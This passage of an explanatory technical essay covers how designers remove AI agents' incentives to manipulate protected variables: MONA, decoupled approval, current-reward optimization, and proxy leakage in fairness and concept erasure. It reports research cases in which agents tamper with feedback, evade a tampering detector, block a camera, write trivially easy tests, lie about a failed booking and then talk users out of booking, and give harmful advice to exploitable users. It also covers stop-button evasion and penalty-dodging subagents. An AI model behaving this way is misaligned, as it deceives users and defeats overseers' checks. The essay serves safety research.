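- **State baseline.** The designer specifies directly how Z tends to change from one step to the next, for example by assuming that a user's favorite topic becomes slightly more of a favorite each day.
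- **Fixed state.** The designer holds Z at its current value, which is reasonable if Z normally changes little.

In each case, the estimate must not depend on the action the agent is considering. Otherwise, the agent could again benefit from changing Z.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path always works, but the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives, so the agent earns only 1 point. The short path earns 10 points, but a person is standing on it, and trying to take it while they are there achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path.

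A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, which earns 10 points. If the simulation instead holds the person's position, Z, fixed at "on the path", the person is still there after the agent barges, so barging and then taking the short path scores 0. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent holds Z at "in the river" when it makes its next decision. The short path then scores 10, so the agent takes it. The last row of the table shows what happens when the agent acts at random with 10 percent probability at each step and so sometimes barges by accident.

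| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Reward with Z held fixed | Average reward if barging cost 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with some random actions | Takes the long path, or the short path if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

In this example, the designer could have subtracted 11 points for barging. The path-specific agent does well under that scoring even though no one specified the deduction. Unlike an agent with the kind of penalty Carey criticized, it also has no reason to keep the person where they are. It won't push the person in to take the short path, but it also won't stop them from falling in.

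### When removing the incentive is enough

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment, Z, "delicate" if it is both manipulable and subtle. Z is manipulable if an agent that deliberately acts on it can easily cause harm, and subtle if it's hard to specify a reward for it. Perhaps no acceptable ranking of Z's values exists, as with people's political views, or perhaps designers can't be trusted to write one down. Designers may also be unable to enforce a reward, as when Z is the agent's reward program, because an agent that rewrites the program also removes the punishment for doing so. The law may forbid the reward, as it might if Z were the market price of an asset. Designers may also leave Z out of the reward on purpose because another system is responsible for it.

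Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if Z is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a hammer. A pause receiver would be stable if the robot could disable it only by a precise sequence of commands, but not if it had a loose cable across the warehouse floor, which the robot could disconnect even with no incentive to do so. In their recommender experiment, users' preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues think stability is hard to prove, and they point out that earlier methods of removing incentives relied on it implicitly.

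The objective can also be hard to measure. Suppose the robot's first move takes it into a busy aisle, which affects both how many boxes it can move and how likely the operator is to pause it. To score this move, the designer has to combine the boxes the robot would move from the busy aisle with the pause signals it would have received in a quiet one. No experiment can put the robot in both aisles at once, so for effects that take more than one step, even controlled experiments can't determine the objective's value without further assumptions. Designers can calculate it in a simulator, but only if the simulator represents the relevant causes correctly.

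### Scoring the future with today's reward

If the protected state is the reward program itself, the designer can hold it fixed by using the current version to judge future events. Let S_t be the state at time t and Θ_t the reward program running at that time. A standard agent deciding at time k maximizes the first of these sums, and current-reward optimization replaces it with the second:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) becomes Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

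The agent predicts future states and scores them all with its current program, so a later change to the program can't raise the score. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber. In the path-specific framework, the idea is a case of the fixed-state method.

One example is a gridworld with rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake. The program is corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent makes the program reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

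With current-reward optimization, the result depends on how the agent predicts its own later actions. If it expects to follow whatever program is running later, it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow the current program, it has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, so it receives the correction along its way and gathers diamonds as intended. The second agent is easier to correct, but the first is more likely to protect its program from accidental damage.

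Both versions assume that the program affects the world only by guiding the agent. If people or other machines could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to persuade them that the agent would cooperate.

A counterfactual reward uses the program that would have been running if the agent had followed a safe policy, instead of the current one. In the gridworld, the safe policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that this would have led the user to correct the program, so it collects diamonds. It can prepare for a correction before the user makes it. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. It also has an incentive to find out what the user would have wanted, which it could do through harmless questions or forceful interrogation.

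Protecting the program doesn't protect its inputs. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents a bonus for satisfying four artificial needs, such as seeing new views and picking up objects. A search had selected this bonus because it helped agents learn two tasks. Metoyer then added an action that reset all the needs to zero and gave the agent the bonus as if it had satisfied them. On a puzzle with a locked door, the success rate averaged over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, lower than with no bonus.

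Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world rather than its raw observations. In one version of their gridworld, the agent can cover its camera lens with pictures of diamonds. An agent that has to predict what it would see with a clean lens still needs to keep track of the real diamonds, so its beliefs can show that it hasn't collected any. This works only if the reward program can interpret those beliefs correctly.

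### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can tamper with its feedback and proposes a training method, decoupled approval, that is meant to remove the incentive to tamper. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely according to the score. The score is an approval rating that should already account for the action's long-term consequences, so training considers only one step at a time.

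Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between working, which the supervisor rates at 1, and tampering, which the supervisor rates at 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. If the agent is rated on the action it carries out, tampering gets 10 and working gets 1. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to both ratings. Working then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the supervisor's preference for working.

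The general proof for policy gradients, a common training method, uses the same independence. Let k be the action the agent asks about, δ its true rating and c the corruption. The average training update is

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)]

where ∇log π(k) is the change in the policy's parameters that would make k more likely. Its average is always zero, so the corruption drops out. This relies on tampering adding the same amount to every rating. If the agent could persuade its supervisor that tampering in particular was a good idea, the corruption would depend on the question and would no longer cancel.

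Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so the agent can corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever wrong by more than 10 points.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
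| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval for the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent tampering rate is a rough measure of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had a rate no higher than that. The detector results show how a penalty can fail. The detector caught every case of tampering by a separately trained agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. That agent tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

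Most of the improvement came from training one step at a time on approval, which reduced tampering from 78 to 18 percent even without decoupling, when the approval was for the action taken. These agents moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't seek them out. The results average only two training runs per method, and Uesato and colleagues warn that short-sighted training may help less on other tasks.

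### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, rely on short-sightedness alone. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step i to maximize its reward at that step plus the rewards it expects later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgment:

r_i + approval_i

The approval score is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn multi-step plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is worthwhile.

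Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an ordinary agent can have a control incentive over every later state and reward, while the MONA agent's control incentive covers only the current step, including the overseer's approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to disable a camera now to collect undeserved reward later, and the designer doesn't have to list the camera as protected state. But the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

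They tried the method in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which earns reward for passing them. The model also earns reward for valid tests, but not for thorough ones. With ordinary training, it wrote tests that were correct but too easy. Its measured reward was high, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.
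- **Deciding on loans.** A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, and then decides using only the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the best legitimate clue, the applicant's cash flow, predicts it 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, though a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA agent scored about as high as cash flow allows.
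- **Pushing boxes.** An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera sees this happen. An agent that plans ahead can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. Agents with a long enough planning horizon learned to do this, and the MONA agent did not.

The loan experiment combines a fairness constraint with an influence constraint. The decision should not depend on a protected attribute, but the agent can pass the attribute to itself through the text it writes in the first step. To check for this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not. This counterfactual test was possible because the applications were synthetic.

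The approval score must not depend on what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-maker and scoring the result. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and the decisions depended on nationality again.

MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the coding task, for example, the agent could write a program that recognizes the test questions and returns the expected answers. MONA also removes only the incentive to tamper that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model that had acquired the tendency from another source could still tamper.

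The designs in the table below differ in what the designer must know beforehand and in whether they penalize influence or only remove the agent's incentive for it.

| Design | What the designer needs to know | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | A baseline state, and which states the agent can reach from where | Influence that reduces what the agent can reach |
| Attainable utility preservation | A do-nothing action, and auxiliary goals that depend on Z | Influence that changes how well the agent could pursue those goals |
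| Preference-shift penalty | How users' preferences change, and which changes are acceptable | Influence that raises engagement, though some incentive remains |
| Path-specific objective | A causal model, and how Z would develop by default | Only the incentive |
| Current-reward optimization | How actions change the environment, and that the reward program affects nothing but the agent | Only the incentive to change the reward program |
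| Counterfactual reward | A safe policy, and how people would update the reward under it | Only the incentive, except that the agent may still seek information |
| Decoupled approval | The long-term value of each action, and that tampering shifts all ratings equally | Only the incentive to corrupt ratings |
| MONA | How useful each step will be, judged without seeing the outcome | Only the incentive to affect later steps |

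## Why does protecting a named variable leave its proxies open?

To protect a pause signal or a user's opinions, a designer has to name the variable. Variables that change along with it stay unprotected, and the agent can respond to them or act through them instead. Fairness researchers ran into this problem first, when companies ignored race or sex but their decisions still depended on it.

### Deleting the attribute

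Suppose a lender deletes each applicant's group from its files but keeps the address. The north of the city is home to 90 of the 100 applicants in Group 1 and 10 of the 100 in Group 2. A rule that approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south never uses group, yet it approves 90 percent of Group 1 and 10 percent of Group 2. The decision and the group share 0.53 bits of mutual information, out of a possible 1.

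*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this "discrimination based on redundant encoding", because the address encodes the group a second time. The best-known case is redlining, in which banks refuse or limit services to whole neighborhoods because the residents are poor or people of color. A company may not know that the encoding exists. The paper cites an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends. Deleting his own answer from his profile would therefore do little to hide his orientation.

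Deleting the address as well may not help, because many weak clues can together reveal the group. If a file holds 25 independent clues and each points to the right group 70 percent of the time, a majority vote among them is right about 98 percent of the time. For this reason, *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) dismisses "fairness through unawareness", the policy of ignoring the protected attribute.

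Demographic parity does catch the address rule, because it compares approval rates between the actual groups. But it protects only the groups the designer named. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who must reach the same share of HIV-positive people as of everyone else, but mainly wants to reach people with AIDS. Suppose the ad goes to 20 percent of the population, and 20 of every 100 HIV-positive people have AIDS. The advertiser can show the ad to those 20 and none of the other 80, and parity still holds for HIV-positive people.

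### Guessing the attribute

Lenders who want to equalize approval rates across groups often have no record of anyone's group, so they guess it from other information. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) proves that parity between the guessed groups does not guarantee parity between the real ones. In one of its counterexamples, converted here to counts, Group 1 has 80 applicants with low scores and 20 with high scores, while Group 2 has 60 with middling scores and 40 with high scores. The lender assigns each applicant to the likelier group for their score, so low scorers go to Group 1 and everyone else to Group 2. It then approves the top-scoring half of each guessed group, which amounts to 60 of the 100 applicants who are really in Group 1 and 40 of the 100 in Group 2.

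| Guessed group | Who is really in it | Who gets a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80 from Group 1 | 40 from Group 1 |
| Group 2 | 20 from Group 1, 100 from Group 2 | 20 from Group 1, 40 from Group 2 |

Both guessed groups have a 50 percent approval rate. The real rates are 60 percent for Group 1 and 40 percent for Group 2.

A rule that is fair when it uses people's actual groups can also become unfair when it uses guesses. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in Group 1 and from 50 to 100 in Group 2. Approving Group 1 applicants above 50 and Group 2 applicants above 75 approves half of each group. But a lender who guesses group from score assigns everyone above 50 to Group 2. Group 1 applicants who score above 50 then face the cutoff of 75, so only 25 percent of Group 1 gets a loan.

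In Generali Lince and colleagues' simulations, guessing each person's group worked only when the guesses were nearly always right. Their method instead uses each person's estimated probability of belonging to each group, and it brought the groups' predictions closer together. A designer who can't observe protected state directly has a similar problem. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, for example, the agent learned to tamper without setting off the detector.

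### Fair labels and unfair predictions

Proxies can also create a disparity that was not in the training data. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, compare the gap between groups in a model's predictions with the gap in the outcomes it was trained to predict. If the predictions have the larger gap, they call the excess "introduced unfairness".

In one example, 80 percent of male applicants have degrees in maths and the rest in statistics, while the proportions are reversed for women. On a hiring test, 51 percent of the mathematicians and 49 percent of the statisticians pass, so men pass 1.2 percentage points more often than women. A pass/fail model scored on accuracy does best by predicting that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap between men and women to 60 points. A model that predicts probabilities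 and is scored by squared error gives mathematicians a 51 percent chance and statisticians 49 percent, which leaves the gap at 1.2 points.

Squared error does not always prevent the problem. Suppose half of the women and half of the men on a music course have high aptitude, and women and men of equal aptitude do equally well in the final exam. The model's only input is the result of an earlier test, which all the high-aptitude men pass but only 90 percent of the high-aptitude women. Five percent of low-aptitude students also pass. The most accurate predictions from this test are on average 4 points lower for women, even though both groups do equally well in the final exam, because a failed test can reflect either low aptitude or the test's bias and the model has no other data to separate the two.

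If the model also knows each student's sex, it can correct for the bias, and the gap disappears. Ashurst and colleagues prove that supplying the protected attribute removes the incentive to introduce a gap in average predictions whenever the best prediction under the loss function is the expected outcome, as it is for squared error. The change can still lower the predictions for some individuals. Here it raises the predicted chance for a woman who failed the early test from 10 to 14 percent, but lowers it from 90.5 to 90.3 percent for a woman who passed.

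Ashurst and colleagues also show that blocking one causal path can move an effect onto another. In their example, reviewers scoring résumés give maths and statistics degrees 5 points each, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model that can't use gender learns to predict these scores from the degree alone. With the same 80–20 gender split as before, its most accurate scores are 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics. The degree seemed legitimate to use, but it now carries part of the reviewers' bias. Any training method that suppresses the effect along "unfair" paths risks transferring it to "fair" ones.

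A path-specific objective for an agent carries the same risk, because it still gives full credit for effects that bypass the named variable.

### A sword, a mace and a missing case

Everitt and colleagues suggest redesigning a recommender so that it is rewarded for the clicks it would have received if users' opinions had stayed the same. Critics have constructed an example from mobile games in which this approach fails.

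A game company's agent picks each new player's first opponent and earns more when the player then buys a more expensive weapon. It can pick a strong opponent with a longsword, which costs, say, $5, or an equally strong one with a flashy mace, which costs $10. New players know that the two weapons are equally good. But a player who loses to the mace concludes that they lost because of the weapon, ranks it above the longsword and buys it. To remove the incentive for this manipulation, the company tells the agent to predict purchases as if the player's ranking had not changed.

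This works if the expensive weapon is another sword. The player learns that swords are useful whichever opponent they meet, and only the player's ranking depends on the match. The agent predicts that a player with the original ranking would buy the cheaper sword either way, so it gains nothing from showing off the expensive one.

A mace, however, handles differently from a sword. A player who loses to one also starts learning how to use it, so their knowledge of the game changes along with their ranking. The agent's data contain only the first two rows of this table, but the company's objective depends on the third.

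| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | How to use a sword | Original | Longsword, $5 |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Mace on top | Mace, $10 |
| Mace | How to use a mace | Original | Never observed |

Two explanations fit the data equally well. If players buy what they rank highest, the missing entry is $5, and the agent has no reason to prefer the mace. If players buy what they know how to use, the missing entry is $10. An agent that has learned the second explanation ignores rankings, as instructed, but uses knowledge as a proxy for them. It will therefore keep matching new players against maces, just as it would have without the safeguard.

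More data may fill in the third row, but with unusual players. A player who loses to a mace and still ranks the weapons equally might be an artist who ignores how powerful they are and buys the mace for its looks. The agent would then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist bought.

### Side effect or manipulation?

In reply, the designers of the diagrams agreed that an agent can still influence a variable after losing the incentive to control it, especially when the variable is correlated with the agent's utility. Everitt and colleagues chose the name "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish control that helps the agent gain utility from control that is a side effect.

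The critics answered that "side effect" understates the danger, because when knowledge and rankings carry information about each other, the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating rankings on purpose. The two sides agree about what the agent would do, but they still disagree about whether a method that permits this behavior has achieved its purpose.

Another response is to hold knowledge fixed too. This works here because the data show what players with the original ranking and no knowledge of maces buy. But the match can affect purchases in other ways. An opponent could take all of a player's possessions, leaving them needing replacements. Each further variable the company holds fixed leaves the agent less able to increase sales, even by acceptable means, and if the company had to fix enough of them, choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

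*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) distinguishes direct incentives from indirect ones, using an emergency stop button as its main example. The design removes the agent's direct incentive to keep people from pressing the button, but the agent's other goals can create an indirect one. If threatening people would help it reach a goal, the threats may work better once it has blocked access to the button. The proposed remedy is for overseers to watch for this and press the button first. If the agent predicts that they will always do so in time, it gains nothing by trying to block access, so the safeguard depends on the overseers' speed as well as on the agent's objective.

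### Variables nobody listed

The designer in the weapons example knew that players' knowledge mattered, but designers often leave out something important altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, all of which people value, and gives the agent a reward that depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so the agent can't raise every attribute at once. In symbols, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute. Each attribute k also has a lowest possible value b_k.

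Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles at some state s*, then

s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the reward leaves out.

If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could do better by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that earns reward, so the state could not have been the end point.

One of their examples is a recommender system. Its overall value to people is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these attributes can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. For illustration, suppose each attribute starts at 5, none can fall below 0, and the agent weights revenue and engagement equally.

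| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| After optimization, nothing protected | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| After optimization, diversity protected | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5 | 0 | 17.2 |
| After optimization, diversity and well-being protected | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Protecting diversity improves the result, but the agent still drives well-being to zero, because well-being is now the only thing it can trade away. If the agent holds every attribute omitted from its reward constant, anything that increases its reward also increases overall value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell doubt that a designer can reliably require this for a large and unknown set of attributes.

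Their second theorem gives conditions under which optimization brings overall value below any given level. For every level of overall value, the set of possible states at or above that level must be compact, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or bad. The lowest possible value of some omitted attribute must also be low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth thinks compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and sometimes it can't. If all four attributes in the recommender example had started at 3, the total would have risen from 12 to 14.1. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every case in which things can get only so bad, although optimizing an incomplete reward can clearly do harm in those cases too.

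Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. With all four attributes at 5, the condition holds, because the best total without any diversity is 17.3, below today's total of 20. With all four at 3, it fails. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the incomplete reward eventually leaves people worse off than when they started. But none of these theorems establishes how soon the harm arrives, so a recommender could improve matters for years first.

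### Acting through another agent

An agent can also build its own intermediary. This can defeat attainable utility preservation, which compares each of the agent's actions with doing nothing. Suppose a warehouse robot builds a second robot and programs it to maximize the original reward. From then on, the first robot does nothing, so its penalty is zero at every step, while the second robot moves boxes and blocks pause signals without any penalty.

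The first robot is still penalized for any change in its abilities while it is building. It might keep this penalty small by building a machine that won't take its orders, since such a machine adds little to the first robot's ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. Nobody has proved that a capable agent could always keep the penalty small this way, or that it couldn't.

How much a subagent weakens a penalty depends on the rule the penalty enforces:

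- **Keep an ability.** A subagent doesn't help the agent evade this rule. If the subagent destroyed the ability, the agent would lose it and pay the penalty.
- **Never gain an ability.** A subagent defeats this rule, because it can have the ability while the agent itself goes without.
- **Hold an ability constant.** A subagent lets the agent increase the ability in practice, but not reduce it.

These rules all concern what the agent can do. A penalty on the pause signal itself would count the second robot's blocking if the baseline is a warehouse where the first robot never built the second. But the designer would then have to name variables one by one again.

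### Training against the obvious lie

Language models trained on user feedback have switched from one form of manipulation to another when a safeguard blocked the first. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model helps a user book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

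Williams and colleagues then used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a filter. It read the conversations and removed the ones it judged harmful before the first model could learn from them. This stopped the first model from learning to lie about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The user then doesn't hear the bad news, the model avoids a bad rating, and the filter is less likely to remove the conversation.

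No filter was clearly best among the several tested, which included one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. In a setting where users ask a chatbot for therapy, the filter recognized most harmful replies, but the model still learned to give them from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

In the same therapy setting, Williams and colleagues made only 2 percent of the users "gameable", meaning they would reward a harmful reply. The other 98 percent rewarded good advice. The model learned to use the users' background descriptions to tell the two groups apart. It encouraged the gameable users in habits such as drug use and gave the others appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not change, because those tests don't include the cues that set off the behavior. Mixing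 up to 75 percent safety examples into the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in this setting.

The users were simulated, and real ones may rate replies differently. The 2 percent result makes this less of a weakness, since it depends on only a few people responding as the simulated users did. Harmful behavior also appeared after training larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters.

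### Proxies the agent makes for itself

A lender's proxies are in a dataset that doesn't change when the lender looks for new ways to tell groups apart. Before approving anyone, the lender can train a separate model to predict applicants' group from address, income and everything else on file, and so measure how much these features reveal. The test has limits, because a stronger model may still be able to predict group from features that were adjusted until the first model failed.

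An agent may create new proxies as it learns. In the MONA loan experiment, a test run on the original applications would not have found the tone that revealed applicants' nationality, because the agent invented it during training. Similarly, an audit of the first booking model for false claims would have missed the habit of discouraging users, which appeared only after the filter had removed the advantage of lying. The fairness papers do not discuss proxies that an agent creates, which limit how well their tests apply to agents. A designer has to repeat the tests as the agent learns, and can test only the channels that someone has thought of.

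Ashurst and colleagues' remedy of giving the model the protected attribute also depends on having the right data. It works in the music example because the data include both women and men among those who passed the early test and among those who failed it, so the model can separate the effect of sex from the effect of aptitude. The game company's agent already has each player's ranking of the weapons, but it has no data on players whose knowledge changed while their ranking stayed the same. The company could collect such data by teaching a random sample of new players to use the mace in a tutorial, without a defeat that makes the weapon look powerful, and recording what they buy.

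## Can the penalty read zero while the influence remains?

The penalty can be zero while the influence remains, even when the designer has named the right variable and closed off its proxies. The penalty depends on an estimate of influence, which may be zero because the program that computes it is too weak to detect the influence, or because effects in opposite directions cancel when the program averages over different situations. Both can happen while the agent's actions still vary, whereas the robot that disables its receiver every minute always acts the same way. Fairness researchers have run into both problems.

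### Removing an attribute with an adversary

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical company that sells data about people to customers whose plans it doesn't know. One customer may care only about accurate predictions, while another may want to discriminate. To guard against both, the company converts each person's data into a list of numbers, V, and sells only V. V should be useful for prediction without revealing the protected attribute.

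In the simplest version, the company trains three neural networks together. An encoder computes V from the data, a classifier predicts the outcome from V, and an adversary predicts the attribute from V. Training alternates between making the adversary more accurate and adjusting the encoder so that the classifier predicts well and the adversary predicts poorly. If training works, the adversary does no better than guessing.

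For two groups, we can score an adversary h by

score(h) = P(h guesses 1 | Group 1) + P(h guesses 2 | Group 2) − 1

Blind guessing scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Madras and colleagues prove that for every rule that makes yes-or-no decisions from V alone,

gap in approval rates ≤ score(h*)

where h* is the best possible adversary. The proof is short. Suppose a lender using V approves 70 percent of Group 1 and 40 percent of Group 2. We can turn its rule into an adversary that guesses "Group 1" for everyone the lender approves and "Group 2" for everyone it refuses. This adversary is right about 70 percent of Group 1 and 60 percent of Group 2, so it scores 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, which is exactly the gap. The best adversary scores at least as high. So if h* scores 0, approval rates are equal even for a customer who wants to discriminate. A similar bound holds for equalized odds if the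 adversary also sees the true outcome.

The guarantee depends on h* being the best possible adversary. A company that trained a weaker one could see a score near 0 and underestimate what a customer could do with V.

### A fresh classifier of the same design

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether an adversary's failure to predict a protected attribute means the attribute has been removed. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either whether a tweet's mood was positive or negative, with labels based on emojis they had removed from the text, or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The protected attributes were race, gender and age, with African-American and Standard American English as a proxy for race. They balanced each dataset so that a random guess would be right half the time.

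After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from V. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets. On the mood task, the adversary's accuracy for race had fallen to 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data, which looks like complete removal, but the attacker reached 56.0 percent.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
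|---|---|---|---|
| Mood | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary's own accuracy was within 4 points of 50 percent in every row. When the groups are the same size, an accuracy of 56.0 percent corresponds to a score of 0.12 in the formula above, so a customer could use V to approve the two groups at rates 12 points apart. An accuracy of 63.1 percent corresponds to a score of 0.26, which would allow a gap of 26 points.

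The difference surprised Elazar and Goldberg. It probably arises because the adversary has to learn from a V that changes at every step, while the attacker learns from a fixed one. The encoder hadn't removed race even from the tweets it trained on. Attackers trained on most of those tweets and tested on the rest recovered race up to 64.3 percent of the time. On the mood task, an attacker tested on new tweets reached 59.7 percent. The tweets that attackers consistently got right contained rarer words, which suggests that those words appeared too seldom in the encoder's training for it to remove what they reveal about race.

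Strengthening the adversary helped only in some settings. On the mood task, using two adversaries raised the leakage (the attacker's accuracy) to 57.4 percent, five lowered it to 54.8 percent, and ten prevented the encoder from learning the task. No variant removed the attribute completely. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should rely on the adversary's score and that a separately trained attacker should be used to check it, preferably on unseen data.

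### Better removal, and what a score at chance level means

Later methods mostly edit the representations of a finished language model. Many of them removed only what a linear classifier could find, which can leave information that a nonlinear classifier can still use. For example, if one group's points form a ring around the other's, a circle separates them but no straight line does so well. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, tested three earlier methods on word vectors from which classifiers had originally predicted gender with 100 percent accuracy. Afterwards, a linear classifier's accuracy was only 54 to 60 percent, but a nonlinear classifier's was still 93 to 96 percent. Their own method trains a nonlinear classifier, moves every vector to the boundary where that classifier is undecided, and repeats with a new classifier. It reduced nonlinear classification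 accuracy to 70 percent.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the general problem largely open, but there has been clear progress since. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) replace the adversary with a formula that measures dependence across a large family of smooth functions at once. In theory, the formula equals zero only if the variables are independent. They then attacked the result with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the accuracy of the best one. On three datasets, that accuracy fell to about chance, 12 to 14 points lower than with the best earlier methods.

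Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, add a network that must reconstruct the original representation from V and the attribute, so that V keeps everything else. On short biographies, a classifier could then identify gender about 56 percent of the time, which is roughly chance, and profession about 74 percent of the time. Simai and colleagues also prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and V is exactly independent of the attribute, V hides the attribute from every classifier and retains all other information. They acknowledge that training on a finite sample need not achieve exact independence, which is the property a user of the method needs to establish.

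Accuracy at chance level is also weaker evidence than it seems when the groups differ in size. Suppose V contains a single yes-or-no feature. Of 100 people, 40 have the feature (30 men and 10 women) and 60 don't (31 men and 29 women). The most accurate classifier predicts "man" for everybody and is right 61 percent of the time, the same accuracy it would have without V. Yet a lender that approves only people with the feature approves 49 percent of the men and 26 percent of the women. Madras and colleagues' score weights both groups equally, so it can detect this gap.

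Adversarial removal is still used, and it can still leave protected information recoverable. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity without revealing their sex, the tissue or the source of the data. To keep the adversary strong, they updated it five times for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, could still recover these attributes afterwards. Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too limited, or that some attributes were correlated with age, in which case removing them fully would conflict with predicting age.

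### Fair to each group, unfair to every combination

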